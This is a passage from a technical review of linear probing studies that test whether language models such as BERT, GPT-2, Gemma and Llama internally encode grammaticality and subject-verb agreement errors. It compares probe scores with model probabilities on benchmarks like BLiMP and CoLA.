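But the representations of the test sentences are the same in both cases. BERT computes the same vector for "smile" in "The farmer near the parents smile" whichever text the probe learned from, and only the probe's weights differ. The score of 0.89 shows that a single linear rule can find most of the errors in BERT's representations of these sentences. The score of 0.73 shows that training on Wikipedia edits produces a worse rule.

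Probes trained on eight times as many Wikipedia sentences did no better in the experiment with unseen verbs, so the amount of data is not the reason. The labels are a more likely cause, since nobody checked that each Wikipedia edit corrects a mistake. Noisy labels make a logistic probe less confident, so fewer verbs reach the 0.5 threshold, even if the probe still ranks them well. The two sets of errors may also differ, since learners probably make many agreement mistakes in short, simple clauses, while fluent writers may slip mostly in long sentences with a misleading noun. That would fit the RoBERTa result on subject relative clauses, but nobody has compared the errors in this way.

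ELECTRA's results are the best evidence that BERT's larger loss is at least partly due to BERT itself. ELECTRA's probes learned from the same Wikipedia sentences, with the same faulty labels, and lost only 0.06, so this data can produce a good probe when the model marks errors clearly enough. The most likely explanation is that BERT's signal is weaker than ELECTRA's, or more mixed up with other properties of the text, so imperfect training data does more damage. This is a real difference between the models, but it does not show that BERT relies on heuristics, because a probe can miss a consistent signal if its training examples are poor.

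For GPT-2, training on Wikipedia gave the higher score, by 0.03. This reversal probably isn't meaningful, because both scores are so close to the baseline and there was only one set of essays to train on.

### What GPT-2's low score means

According to the summary of results in the 2022 paper, GPT-2 and left-to-right XLNet do not *linearly* encode enough information to tell correct verbs from wrong ones. The conclusion omits "linearly" and makes the much stronger claim that GPT-2 and XLNet do not encode information for detecting agreement errors.

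GPT-2 had the information it needed as input, because the subject comes before the verb in every construction in the test. By the time GPT-2 processes "smile", it has already processed "farmer". The model also tracks the subject's number in some form. *Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing* (2023) reports that disabling a small part of the same version of GPT-2 destroyed its ability to make verbs agree with their subjects in sentences where another noun comes right before the verb.

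A low F1 doesn't show how much of this information reaches the verb. At layer 11, GPT-2's probe scored 0.21, half the baseline. In two-verb sentences, which make up most of the test, a probe could get this score by flagging 18% of all verbs at random or by finding 12% of the errors with no false alarms. In the second case, lowering the threshold might show that the probe generally scores errors higher than correct verbs. Precision and recall would show which case is closer, but Davis and colleagues report only F1.

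Another limitation is that the probe is linear. The verb's representation might contain the subject's number and the verb's number as separate features, and no linear rule can detect a mismatch from those two features alone. Davis's doctoral thesis, *On the evaluation and application of neural language models* (2023), reports a related result for models trained specifically for error detection. All of them strongly encoded noun number linearly, but they varied markedly in how well they detected errors, so encoding a noun's number is evidently not enough to catch a wrong verb.

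It also matters which word's representation the probe uses. GPT-2 chooses between "smile" and "smiles" using the representation of the previous word, "parents". It then uses the representation of "smile" to predict what follows, here a full stop. Whether "smile" was correct has little bearing on that second prediction, though it has some, since a text with one mistake is more likely to contain others. GPT-2 could therefore be good at choosing verbs and still not clearly represent a mismatch after a wrong verb appears.

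The results support only the claim that these linear probes, at this threshold, could not detect the errors from GPT-2's representations of the verbs. The information may still have been present in the model, and later sentence-level probes by Wang and colleagues found that the hidden states of autoregressive models capture grammaticality to some extent.

### Reading direction and training task

The obvious explanation for the gap between masked and autoregressive models is that masked models can use context from both sides. XLNet allows a fairly direct test, because Davis and colleagues ran the same trained model with and without the context on the right. Adding that context raised its best score from 0.48 to 0.59 after training on essays, and from 0.43 to 0.51 after training on Wikipedia.

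XLNet remained about 0.2 behind RoBERTa, the weaker of the two masked models, even with context from both sides available. Direction can therefore explain at most part of the gap. It would also be a strange explanation for the template sentences, where the words before the verb are enough to show that the verb is wrong. Liu and colleagues had attributed the OpenAI transformer's weak results across their tasks to its lack of context from the right, but error detection was one of the tasks where it beat ELMo.

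The models also differ in their training text. BERT and ELECTRA were trained on books and Wikipedia, GPT-2 on web pages, and RoBERTa and XLNet on all three. This could contribute to GPT-2's low score, but it poorly explains the difference between RoBERTa and XLNet, which were trained on similar text.

The remaining explanation is the training task. Davis and colleagues suggest that masked training may help a model represent errors, and they can't rule out an effect of the random words that BERT and RoBERTa are given in training. Those words almost never produce agreement errors. With a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens and random replacements at 1.5% of positions, BERT would see "smiles" replaced with "smile" about once in two million occurrences. Any benefit from the random words would have to come from learning more generally to detect whether a word fits its context.

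BERT's training might explain that habit. BERT has to use its final representation at each selected position to predict the original word there. In a fifth of cases, the position already contains a visible word, which may be right or wrong, so BERT has to check that word against its context. GPT-2 only has to predict the next word. XLNet is trained to predict the words of a sentence in shuffled orders, so it can use context on both sides, but it also never has to check a word it has already received. This would explain why XLNet, though bidirectional, scores more like GPT-2 than like BERT.

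This idea would also fit BERT's peak in the final layer, though not RoBERTa's peak at layer 5. The 2022 results can't isolate the cause because they cover only five models, which differ in several respects at once. Researchers could test the idea by training two copies of BERT, one with the usual mixture and one in which mask markers replace all the selected words, and probing both.

### Why the probes never flag nouns

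The training labels are enough to explain why the probes never flag "authors" in "The authors laughs". But Davis and colleagues cite evidence that models encode number differently for nouns and verbs. A rule that works for verbs might then fail on nouns, even if the noun's representation also reflects the error.

Yin and colleagues trained their classifier only on labels for whole sentences. At BERT's final layer, the wrong verb was still among the two most heavily weighted words 93% of the time, so the verb seems to carry a strong signal of the error even when the labels don't mark it. The other word could have been the subject, however, so this result doesn't rule out a signal in the noun.

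A second experiment in the same paper suggests that an incorrect verb can also make BERT assign a lower probability to its subject. Yin and colleagues took learners' sentences that contained an agreement error, hid one of the words near the verb, and measured how much the error lowered the probability BERT gave to the hidden word. The drop was largest for the word directly before the verb, which is often the subject. A second probe, trained on the same sentences with the error label moved from the verb to its subject, could test whether BERT's representation of the subject also encodes the error when the subject is visible.

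Davis and colleagues leave open whether a model represents the error as a single feature or as a combination of the noun's number and the verb's. The linear probe's success on BERT and ELECTRA narrows this down a little, because the probe could not have succeeded with only two separate number features. The verb's representation must contain something that already reflects the mismatch, though this could be a by-product of some other computation, such as an estimate of how well the word fits its context.

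### The missing behavioural comparison

Davis and colleagues conclude that language models do well on behavioural tests of agreement, but that their encoding of agreement does not robustly extend to detecting errors. They took the behavioural result from other studies and did not measure the models' preferences between correct and wrong verbs in the probe sentences.

Comparing their scores with published ones is risky because the measures differ. For example, Goldberg reports 85% accuracy for BERT on agreement across a prepositional phrase, while the Wikipedia-trained probe has an overall F1 of 0.73. A probe that labelled 85% of verbs correctly would have an F1 of only 0.74 in two-verb sentences, where one verb in four is wrong. BERT's apparent shortfall could therefore be largely due to the difference between accuracy and F1.

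For GPT-2, the contrast is probably real, but its size is unknown. *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models* (2021) measured how strongly the next larger version, GPT-2 Medium, preferred correct verbs to wrong ones. A noun phrase or clause between subject and verb weakened the preference, while adverbs that took up the same distance had little effect, so GPT-2 Medium is sensitive to the structure between subject and verb. The preference was also always stronger for plural subjects than for singular ones, a bias that an overall score would hide. The smaller GPT-2 may not behave the same way on the template sentences.

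Researchers also can't assume that a model with good probe scores will do well on behavioural tests. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (2025) examined 32 models, using probes that recover the grammatical links between words. The accuracy of these probes did not clearly predict how often a model assigned the higher probability to the grammatical sentence in BLiMP's minimal pairs. The finding doesn't apply directly to GED probes, which detect errors instead of sentence structure. It is still a good reason to run both tests on the same models and the same sentences before concluding that a model has more of one kind of knowledge than the other.

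## Comparing the probe's verdicts with the model's probabilities

Running both tests on the same sentences takes little extra work. When an autoregressive model processes "The farmer near the parents smile", a single pass yields the probability of each word and all the hidden states. Adding up the log probabilities gives one score for the sentence, and applying a sentence-level probe to the hidden state of the last token, usually the full stop, gives another. The probe is applied there because no earlier token's hidden state can reflect the whole sentence. With a GED probe, the researcher can also compare the probe's verdict on a single verb, "smile", with the probability that the model gave it after "The farmer near the parents".

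Masked models need more passes because the usual substitute for a sentence's probability, the pseudo-log-likelihood, requires hiding each word in turn and adding up the log probabilities of the hidden words. Each of these probabilities comes from a sentence with one word hidden, whereas the probe uses the complete sentence.

### Paired and unpaired scoring

Researchers can compare the probe's scores with the model's probabilities using paired accuracy or AUC. Paired accuracy is the share of minimal pairs in which the grammatical sentence has the higher score. AUC also compares grammatical sentences with ungrammatical ones from other pairs, so the probe can do better on one measure and the model's probabilities on the other.

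| Pair | Log probability (correct / wrong) | Probe score (correct / wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −10 / −12 | 3 / −2 |
| 2 | −20 / −22 | 2 / −1 |
| 3 | −30 / −32 | 0 / 1 |

Log probability is higher for the correct sentence in all three pairs, while the probe gets the third pair wrong, so their paired accuracies are 100% and 67%. The probe does better when every correct sentence is compared with every wrong one. It orders eight of these nine combinations correctly, for an AUC of 0.89, while log probability orders six correctly, for an AUC of 0.67.

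A simple model makes the difference precise. Suppose each score is the sum of a part that both sentences in a pair share, a bonus δ for being grammatical, and random noise. If the shared part has standard deviation σₘ, the noise has standard deviation σₑ, and both follow a normal distribution, then

paired accuracy = Φ(δ / √(2σₑ²))

AUC = Φ(δ / √(2σₘ² + 2σₑ²))

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below *x*. The shared part has no effect on paired accuracy but lowers the AUC. In the case of probability, it consists largely of the message, which is how Hu and colleagues explain why unpaired sentences overlap so much.

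Paired accuracy better shows whether grammar affects a score at all. The AUC comes closer to what Leivada and colleagues demand, because it measures how well a score can identify an ungrammatical sentence without its partner.

### A probe trained on damaged sentences

Wang and colleagues presented the most detailed comparison of this kind at a computational linguistics conference in July 2026. They sampled 50,000 sentences from Wall Street Journal articles and Project Gutenberg books and divided them into thirds. In the first third they inserted one to five random words per sentence. In the second they deleted one to five words, so that "They allowed this country to be credible" became "They allowed to be credible". In the last they shuffled five neighbouring words. They labelled the originals "grammatical" and the damaged versions "ungrammatical". Claude Opus 4.6 judged about 6% of a sample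 of originals unacceptable, which roughly matches the share of damaged sentences that were still acceptable.

They trained a linear probe on the last token's hidden state in six autoregressive base models, which have had no further training to follow instructions. The models had 1 to 9 billion parameters. The probe usually worked best on held-out damaged sentences at layers near the middle, such as layer 18 of 42 in Google's Gemma-2-9B. They compared the probe with the average log probability per token, which did better than the total log probability.

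The test sets were BLiMP, SyntaxGym and CoLA, a collection of 10,657 single sentences with acceptability labels. None of the training sentences came from these sets, so a good result cannot come from learning a benchmark's templates. The table gives the probability score first and the probe score second, using rounded midpoints of the published 95% confidence intervals.

| Model | BLiMP, paired accuracy | BLiMP, AUC | CoLA, AUC | SyntaxGym, AUC |
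|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.79 / 0.84 | 0.61 / 0.74 | 0.68 / 0.79 | 0.53 / 0.68 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.78 / 0.85 | 0.61 / 0.76 | 0.69 / 0.82 | 0.53 / 0.64 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.75 / 0.87 | 0.58 / 0.77 | 0.64 / 0.80 | 0.52 / 0.62 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.75 / 0.88 | 0.58 / 0.79 | 0.64 / 0.80 | 0.52 / 0.69 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.78 / 0.85 | 0.61 / 0.76 | 0.68 / 0.79 | 0.53 / 0.63 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.80 / 0.81 | 0.62 / 0.72 | 0.69 / 0.75 | 0.54 / 0.58 |

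The probe wins throughout, and on BLiMP it wins by more when the sentences are unpaired. For Gemma-2-9B, the lead is 0.13 on pairs and 0.21 on AUC. For OLMo-3-7B, the probe is only about 0.01 ahead on pairs but 0.10 ahead on AUC. (The probability scores of the two Gemma models are identical in every column. Their results by phenomenon confirm the 0.75 for both, but the match on CoLA and SyntaxGym could be a copying error.)

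Gemma-2-9B's BLiMP figures, when put into the formulas above, suggest why the probe gains more on AUC. If we ignore the bonus, the part that both sentences in a pair share would account for about 90% of the variance in log probability but only about half of the variance in the probe's score. These estimates are rough because the effect of an error varies considerably among BLiMP's 67 sets, but they suggest that the probe filters out much of the message, though far from all of it.

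The comparison somewhat favours the probe, because it was trained on tens of thousands of labelled sentences, while the probability score had no training in telling good sentences from bad ones. Some of the probe's advantage may therefore come from the labels. But the labels only marked crude errors, and a classifier trained to spot missing and shuffled words would not detect the agreement error in "The farmer near the parents smile" unless the model represented both kinds of error in a similar way.

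Wang and colleagues also asked the models directly, using a prompt with worked examples. For every model and dataset, the probe classified single sentences more accurately than the prompted model did. The two smallest models answered almost at random on BLiMP, perhaps because they were too small to learn the task from a few examples.

### Where probability does better

Phenomena differ widely in ways the averages don't show. The table compares the models with the best and worst probes, again with the probability result first.

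| Phenomenon | Gemma-2-9B, pairs | Gemma-2-9B, AUC | OLMo-3-7B, pairs | OLMo-3-7B, AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement | 0.83 / 0.95 | 0.61 / 0.86 | 0.88 / 0.88 | 0.64 / 0.76 |
| Agreement of words like "themselves" | 0.99 / 0.98 | 0.65 / 0.93 | 0.99 / 0.90 | 0.69 / 0.81 |
| Words like "ever" | 0.71 / 0.91 | 0.59 / 0.81 | 0.72 / 0.88 | 0.58 / 0.77 |
| Islands | 0.65 / 0.78 | 0.55 / 0.72 | 0.72 / 0.74 | 0.62 / 0.70 |
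| Ellipsis | 0.82 / 0.74 | 0.59 / 0.67 | 0.87 / 0.71 | 0.63 / 0.63 |

On subject-verb agreement, the probe's paired accuracy was 0.88 to 0.97 across the six models, compared with 0.79 to 0.88 for probability. Its AUC was 0.76 to 0.86, compared with 0.60 to 0.64. All six models process text from left to right, so a linear probe can clearly detect agreement errors in models trained this way. This makes it less likely that reading direction alone explains the near-baseline scores that Davis and colleagues found for GPT-2. The two results do not conflict, because their model was much smaller, they had 1,936 training sentences, and they probed the verb itself instead of the end of the sentence.

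Probability was more accurate than the probe on ellipsis pairs in all six models. A typical ungrammatical sentence ends "and Stacey cleans a few important", with no noun after "important". The same was true of words like "themselves", where probability was right in 98–99% of pairs and the probe in 90–98%. Yet the probe's AUC was much higher for these words and equal or higher for ellipsis. Both phenomena are real cases of the split in the invented example.

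For OLMo-3-7B, the result depends heavily on the measure. The probe and probability nearly tied on BLiMP pairs when averaged over 12 phenomena, with probability doing better on seven, the probe on four, and the two tying on one. On AUC, the probe did better on eleven and tied on one. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* also found mixed results on pairs, using a simpler probe that trailed probability by up to 13.4 percentage points in small models and led by up to 6.9 in larger ones.

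### Plausible sentences and other languages

Wang and colleagues also compared the probe with probability on three sets of grammatical sentences that differ only in plausibility, such as "The actor won the award" and "The actor won the battle". Probability did substantially better than the probe at telling the sensible sentences from the odd ones. This is good evidence that the probe's advantage is specific to grammar, since a less noisy measure of overall probability should have done better on plausibility too. Plausibility may still affect the probe.

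The probe was trained only on English, but it also worked on sentences in six other languages. It scored them using the hidden states of the four Llama and Gemma models, and the results were strongest for Gemma-2-9B.

| Language | AUC, probability | AUC, probe |
|---|---|---|
| Swedish | 0.66 | 0.83 |
| Dutch | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| Italian | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| Russian | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| Japanese | 0.59 | 0.70 |
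| Chinese | 0.58 | 0.67 |

The advantage was smaller in the other models, and there was none for Llama-3.2-1B on Japanese. On Dutch, the better method again depended on the measure. In all four models, the probe had the higher AUC, but probability was more accurate on minimal pairs (0.84 versus 0.77 in Llama-3.1-8B, for example). On Chinese minimal pairs, the probe was more accurate in all four models.

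Transfer from other languages was weaker. When Wang and colleagues trained probes for Llama-3.2-1B on any of the six other languages, the AUC on the remaining five was between 0.49 and 0.60. They suggest that the model's representations are organised mainly around English, which dominates its training text. But they trained these probes on benchmark sentences in each language and the English probe on damaged newspaper and book text, so the difference in training data may partly explain the weaker transfer.

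### How few numbers the probe needs

A hidden state in these models has between 2,048 and 4,096 numbers. To find out how many of them matter, Wang and colleagues joined the hidden states of all layers and trained a probe with a penalty on the absolute size of the weights, which pushes most weights to exactly zero. They then trained an ordinary probe on the numbers with nonzero weights. Probes restricted to 0.01% of the joined numbers, or about ten, still worked well on BLiMP.

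The signal for grammaticality is probably spread across many parts of the model rather than confined to those ten places, with a few parts carrying an unusually large share. Probes trained on randomly chosen sets of the same size also performed well above chance. The selected sets did better, and their lead grew as the sets shrank. The selected numbers came from many layers, with the highest concentration in the last.

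### Why the weak correlation is less informative than it looks

Wang and colleagues measured how closely the probe's scores follow the model's probabilities. The Spearman correlation, which compares the two rankings of the sentences, ranged from 0.23 to 0.31 on BLiMP, 0.34 to 0.47 on CoLA, and 0.09 to 0.30 on SyntaxGym. They take this as a sign that the probe captures information distinct from the probabilities.

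The correlation says less than that, because probability separates the sentences so poorly to begin with. Suppose a perfect detector gives every grammatical sentence a 1 and every ungrammatical sentence a 0. If half the sentences are grammatical, as in BLiMP, the detector's Spearman correlation with another score is

√3 · (AUC of the other score − 0.5)

For Gemma-2-9B's probabilities this comes to √3 · 0.08, or 0.14, but the probe's actual correlation is 0.23. In all six models, the probe correlates more strongly with probability than a perfect detector would. Its scores must therefore reflect something besides grammaticality that also affects probability, which might be the plausibility of the message or the severity of the error.

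In a second experiment, Wang and colleagues trained a linear model on undamaged text to predict the average log probability from the hidden states, then tested it on sentences from the three English benchmarks. It explained 51–68% of the variance using only the last token and 55–73% using every token. The layer the probe reads therefore contains a good deal of information about probability, even though the probe's scores correlate only weakly with probability.

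These findings are compatible. A hidden state could, in principle, consist of two unrelated numbers, one for the sentence's probability and one for whether it contains an error. A linear model could then recover the probability perfectly from the first, a probe could detect errors perfectly from the second, and the two results would be uncorrelated. Real hidden states don't separate the information this neatly, but they have thousands of dimensions, more than enough to hold both kinds.

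The second experiment does rule out the idea that the probe has no access to probability. Wang and colleagues also gave the probe the log probability as an extra input and found no consistent improvement. They suggest that the useful part was already in the hidden states. Probability may instead have nothing to add, and the experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

Comparing the two measures within minimal pairs would be more informative. An error lowers both the sentence's probability and its probe score. Because the two sentences in a pair convey nearly the same message, subtracting one sentence's score from the other's largely removes the message's effect. If the drop in probability closely matched the drop in probe score from pair to pair, the probe might be detecting the error's effect on probability. If it did not, the case for a separate representation of grammaticality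 would be much stronger.

### Probes trained on BLiMP itself

In earlier work, He, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained probes directly on the BLiMP benchmark. Their paper, *Decoding Probing*, borrowed the idea from neuroscience, where researchers try to work out from brain activity what a person has seen or heard. They used a separate logistic probe for each of BLiMP's 67 sets at each of the 48 layers of GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2. Each probe learned from nine tenths of a set and labelled the remaining tenth, and they repeated this until every tenth had served as the test.

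They ran the same procedure on ELMo and on GloVe's fixed word vectors. To represent a sentence with GloVe, they averaged the vectors of its words, which discards word order. The GloVe probes still had an F1 above 0.9 on 26 of the 67 sets. One of BLiMP's contrasts suggests how a probe can do this without word order. "No boy knew fewer than six guys" is grammatical and "No boy knew at most six guys" is not. If "at most" occurs only in the ungrammatical sentences of a set, a probe can do the task by detecting those two words.

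He and colleagues dropped these 26 sets and examined GPT-2 XL on the other 41. Scores rose through roughly the first third of the layers and then declined slightly. On average, the probes came within 1% of their best score at about layer 14 for purely syntactic phenomena, layer 16 for word forms and agreement, and layer 20 for phenomena that also involve meaning, such as the use of "ever". Sets whose sentences had deeper grammatical structure relative to their length also tended to need more layers (a correlation of 0.58). But a set with a GloVe score below 0.9 can still contain word cues, and the training and test sentences came from the same templates.

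Training a probe on the benchmark becomes a bigger problem when its scores are compared with the model's probabilities. *Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects* (He, Nie and colleagues, 2024) compares probes, sentence probabilities and direct questions on the same minimal pairs, using Llama and Qwen models. The probes scored highest (97% on syntax) and the direct questions lowest (56.1% on syntax). The paper concludes that models know more than their outputs show, and that probing could serve as a reliable ground truth for what a model knows.

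They did include a correction for what the probe might learn by itself. They gave every sentence a random vector, trained a probe on those, and adjusted the real score:

corrected score = raw score · (1 + (0.5 − random score) / 0.5)

If the random vectors give 0.5, the score stays the same, and if they give 0.6, it falls by a fifth. But a random vector contains no information about a sentence's words, so a probe cannot use it to detect "at most". The correction should therefore miss the kind of cue that made GloVe successful. The probes were also trained on examples from each set, while the probabilities were computed without them, so the gap cannot show that probabilities understate what the models know.

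Wang and colleagues also trained a probe on BLiMP and tested it on their damaged text, where it had an AUC of 0.97 or 0.98 for every model. Probes trained on the damaged text did much worse on BLiMP, with AUCs of 0.72 to 0.79. Crude damage is evidently easy to detect, so the subtle errors in BLiMP are a harder test.

### Tree probes across 32 models

If probes and probabilities measure the same knowledge, models with better probe scores should also be better at choosing the grammatical sentence. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, by Agarwal, Jian, Manning and Murty, tested this for probes that recover a sentence's dependency tree, a diagram that links each word to the word it depends on. In "The prints of every vase aggravate Nina", for example, the tree links "prints" directly to "aggravate".

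The main tool was the structural probe, which learns a matrix *B* such that the squared distance

‖*B*(*h*ᵢ − *h*ⱼ)‖²

between the transformed representations of two words approximates the number of links between them in the tree. The predicted tree connects all the words while keeping the total distance as short as possible, and the probe's score is the share of correct links it contains. A second probe is a variant with a more restricted kind of matrix. The third, the head-word probe, predicts for each word which other word it depends on.

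Agarwal and colleagues trained these probes on about 40,000 newspaper sentences for 32 models of up to 8 billion parameters, including RoBERTa and ELECTRA. They chose the best layer for each model and applied the probe to the grammatical sentences in BLiMP. They then fitted a line through 32 points, one per model:

BLiMP accuracy = β₀ + β₁ · probe score + error

A model with generally better hidden states might do well on both measures for reasons unrelated to syntax. The researchers therefore added a control probe trained to recover the distance between two words' GloVe vectors. It compared only words with the same part of speech, so that it could not rely on grammatical categories. They trained one version on the best layers for the structural probe and another on the best layers for the head-word probe.

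| Predictor of overall BLiMP accuracy | Slope β₁ | *p* | Adjusted R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural probe | 0.133 | 0.117 | 0.049 |
| Restricted variant | 0.127 | 0.157 | 0.035 |
| Head-word probe | 0.000 | 0.998 | −0.033 |
| Control probe, structural layers | 0.127 | 0.165 | 0.032 |
| Control probe, head-word layers | 0.043 | 0.031 | 0.117 |

The *p* column gives the probability of a slope at least this far from zero if there were no relationship. None of the tree probes significantly predicted BLiMP accuracy. The only significant predictor was a control probe that had learned nothing about sentence structure, and it explained little of the variation in accuracy.

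On subject-verb agreement, where the tree should matter most, the structural probe's slope was slightly negative (−0.108) and far from significant. Two of the tree probes predicted accuracy on words like "themselves". But the control probe predicted accuracy on irregular verb forms about equally well, which suggests an isolated success among so many tests may be a coincidence.

The researchers also checked, sentence by sentence, whether the structural probe found the one link that matters in four difficult sets, such as the link between "prints" and "aggravate". In three of the four sets, most models had a mismatch in 40–60% of cases, where either the probe found the link but the model preferred the wrong sentence, or the probe missed the link but the model preferred the correct one. A further test on all 67 sets compared the probe's trees for pairs the model got right with those for pairs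 it got wrong. The trees for the pairs it got right were significantly better in at least five models on only eight sets.

These results do not rule out a modest relationship. With 32 models, the structural probe's slope has a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.04 to 0.30. At the upper end, a model with a tree score ten points higher would be three points more accurate on BLiMP. The models' overall accuracies also ranged only from about 78% to 86%, which makes any relationship harder to detect.

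### From tree probes to error probes

The finding applies only partly to error probes. Identifying the subject is only one step in detecting an agreement error, so a model can represent the link between "prints" and "aggravate" perfectly and still miss a mismatch between them. The overall tree score also counts every link in the sentence, and most of those links are irrelevant to the error. The tree probes processed only the grammatical sentences, so they had no errors to detect.

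The accuracy of the two types of probe probably also depends on different factors. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025) found that tree probes are less accurate for links between distant words and links deep in the tree, but that the predictability of the words makes no difference. An error usually makes a word less predictable, so an error probe might well depend on predictability.

The six models in the study by Wang and colleagues do not show a closer match between probe accuracy and behaviour, even though an error probe targets the same distinction as BLiMP. The two Gemma models had the lowest paired accuracy by probability and the best probes, while OLMo-3-7B had the highest accuracy by probability and the worst probe. Six models from three families are too few to establish a pattern, but these results do not support using one score in place of the other.

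*Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* concludes that output tests should remain the gold standard for measuring a model's syntactic competence, because tree probes fail to reveal it. He et al. also find a gap between probe and output results, but they draw nearly the opposite conclusion and treat the probe as the standard. Both conclusions depend on assuming that one measure is correct, which a mismatch between the two measures cannot establish. Output tests are the better guide to which sentence a model will assign a higher probability, though they can miss distinctions that exist only in its hidden states. Probes can find such distinctions, but the model may never use them when it predicts a word.

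## Checking that the probe reads grammar and not something that goes with it

Ungrammatical sentences usually differ from grammatical ones in more than grammar. They tend to be less probable and to make less sense, and in a benchmark they may contain words that the grammatical sentences lack. A probe can use any of these differences, and we can't tell which from its score alone. The remedy is to test the probe on sentences where grammaticality and the other property are uncorrelated.

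| Rival explanation | Test | Result if the rival is right |
|---|---|---|
| Likely strings | Train on improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones | Accuracy falls below chance |
| Plausible meanings | Test on grammatical sentences that differ only in plausibility or truth | The probe separates them |
| Particular words | Test on other vocabulary or another language | Accuracy falls to chance |
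| Similar training and test sentences | Test on another construction from another source | Accuracy falls to chance |

Jane Li and Najoung Kim ran all four kinds of test in *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (July 2026). The paper covers 25 autoregressive models with 14 million to 14 billion parameters, including all four sizes of GPT-2.

### A probe made from two averages

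Li and Kim used a mass-mean probe, a tool from research on truth. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, introduced it to separate true statements about cities, numbers and Spanish words from false ones. For grammaticality, the formulas are

θ = μ₁ − μ₀

p(grammatical) = sigmoid(θ · *x*)

where μ₁ is the average representation of the grammatical training sentences, μ₀ is the average for the ungrammatical ones, and *x* is the representation of a new sentence. The probe labels the sentence grammatical if θ · *x* is above zero.

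A logistic probe would usually be more accurate than a mass-mean probe, because it can learn to cancel out irrelevant properties. Suppose a representation is two numbers, (*g* + *f*, *f*), where *g* is 1 for grammatical sentences and −1 for ungrammatical ones, and *f* depends on the topic and is equally often −2, 0 or 2. A logistic probe can subtract the second number from the first and get every sentence right. The two class averages are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so the mass-mean probe uses only the first number and gets four of the six combinations right. But the mass-mean probe's direction, unlike the logistic probe's, is exactly the one in which the representation moves when only grammaticality changes.

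Marks and Tegmark correct for such interference by multiplying θ by the inverse of the data's covariance matrix, but only when the training and test sentences come from the same source. Li and Kim left this correction out because they wanted to know how much they could learn from the difference between the averages alone.

Before fitting the probe, they also averaged all representations of each token and subtracted that average from each representation. The result for "smile" in a given sentence shows only how it differs from the average "smile", so the probe can't simply learn that "smile" is usually wrong and "are" is usually right.

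Centring helps less with whole sentences, which Li and Kim represented by the final full stop or question mark. Subtracting the average representation of a full stop removes nothing specific to the other words, so a cue like "at most" would remain. Centring can also remove information about the error itself when a word occurs only in ungrammatical sentences, because the word's average then includes the error's effect.

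### What counts as a success

For most combinations of training and test data, Li and Kim fitted 100 probes, each on a random sample of 1,600 sentences, and compared them with probes fitted to shuffled labels. They counted a combination as a success if the real probes were significantly more accurate, by at least five percentage points on average. They chose five points because probes applied just before an error, where there should be no error to detect, scored between 2.62 points below and 1.65 points above the shuffled-label probes.

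The five-point margin matters more than the significance test, because with 100 runs on overlapping samples, even a tiny difference can be significant. But five points is still a low bar. Shuffled labels give about 50% accuracy on a balanced set, so a probe that is right 56% of the time would count as a success.

In the first experiment, the probes were trained on LI-Adger, a collection of 4,066 example sentences from linguistics papers and a syntax textbook, and tested on BLiMP. The smallest model, Pythia-14m, succeeded on nine of BLiMP's 67 sets (13.4%), and Qwen3-14B succeeded on 63 (94.0%). Every model except Pythia-14m succeeded on at least 27. The training sentences contain many kinds of error and come from a different source than the test sentences, so shared templates can't explain these results.

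On minimal pairs, the probe did worse than the model's probabilities in small models, but its relative performance improved with model size. The difference between the two had a correlation of 0.79 with the logarithm of the number of parameters. Small models may represent grammaticality less clearly, but the choice of layer could also matter. Li and Kim probed only the final layer, whereas Wang and colleagues chose the best layer for each model, usually one near the middle.

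The comparison also gives a first reason to doubt that the probe only tracks sentence probability. The probe beat probability on some BLiMP sets in nearly all models, and lost to it on others in nearly all models. If the probe were just a noisy copy of sentence probability, it should have done worse on every set.

### Before, at and after the error

Annotations for 40 of BLiMP's sets mark the word at which the sentence becomes ungrammatical, such as "likes" in "These dogs likes to jump". Li and Kim trained separate probes on the token before this word, on the word itself and on the final punctuation mark. If the probes respond to grammaticality, the first should detect nothing and the other two should detect the error. This happened in all 25 models.

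The result before the error is weaker evidence than it seems. In "These dogs like / likes to jump", the words before the verb are identical, so an autoregressive model computes identical representations for them, and no probe could tell the sentences apart before the verb. The control is informative only for pairs that already differ before the error, such as "No students have ever" and "Most students have ever", where a probe that relied on particular words might have separated the sentences too soon.

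More combinations succeeded at the end of the sentence than at the wrong word, but the successful probes were more accurate at the wrong word. The signal is apparently clearer there and more uniform across errors by the end of the sentence.

### Transfer to other kinds of error

The same experiment tested every probe on all 40 sets, or 1,600 combinations per model at each position. At the end of the sentence, the share of combinations that succeeded ranged from 7.8% for Pythia-14m to 94.4% for Llama-3.1-8B. Many probes trained on one kind of error therefore worked on others. Leaving out the combinations where both sets test the same phenomenon lowered the success rate by only about four percentage points at the error and two at the end of the sentence.

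A probe can do well on one dataset by tracking the wrong property, so it is useful to test whether it transfers to others. In one of the models that Marks and Tegmark studied, true and false statements of the form "*x* is larger than *y*" separated in one direction, and "*x* is smaller than *y*" statements separated in the opposite direction. A probe trained on the first kind would have tracked something other than truth. In a larger model, both kinds separated in the same direction.

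The grammar probes were about 14 points more accurate at the error, and seven points more accurate at the end of the sentence, when the training and test sets covered the same phenomenon. Some of this advantage may come from similar sentences rather than similar grammar. Li and Kim measured how closely each pair of sets matched in sentence length, vocabulary and representations, and all three measures helped to predict accuracy. After they removed these effects statistically, accuracy was still well above the level for shuffled labels.

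The two sentences in a minimal pair resemble the training sentences almost equally, so the probe could not have identified the ungrammatical one from similarity alone. Similarity can only make a rule learned from one set of sentences easier to apply to another.

### Unlikely sentences that are grammatical

Li and Kim tested whether the probe was detecting probability rather than grammar by reversing the usual link between the two in its training data. They took grammatical sentences from the least probable 20% and ungrammatical ones from the most probable 20%, always from outside the set they were testing. A second version of the training data strengthened the usual link by combining probable grammatical sentences with improbable ungrammatical ones.

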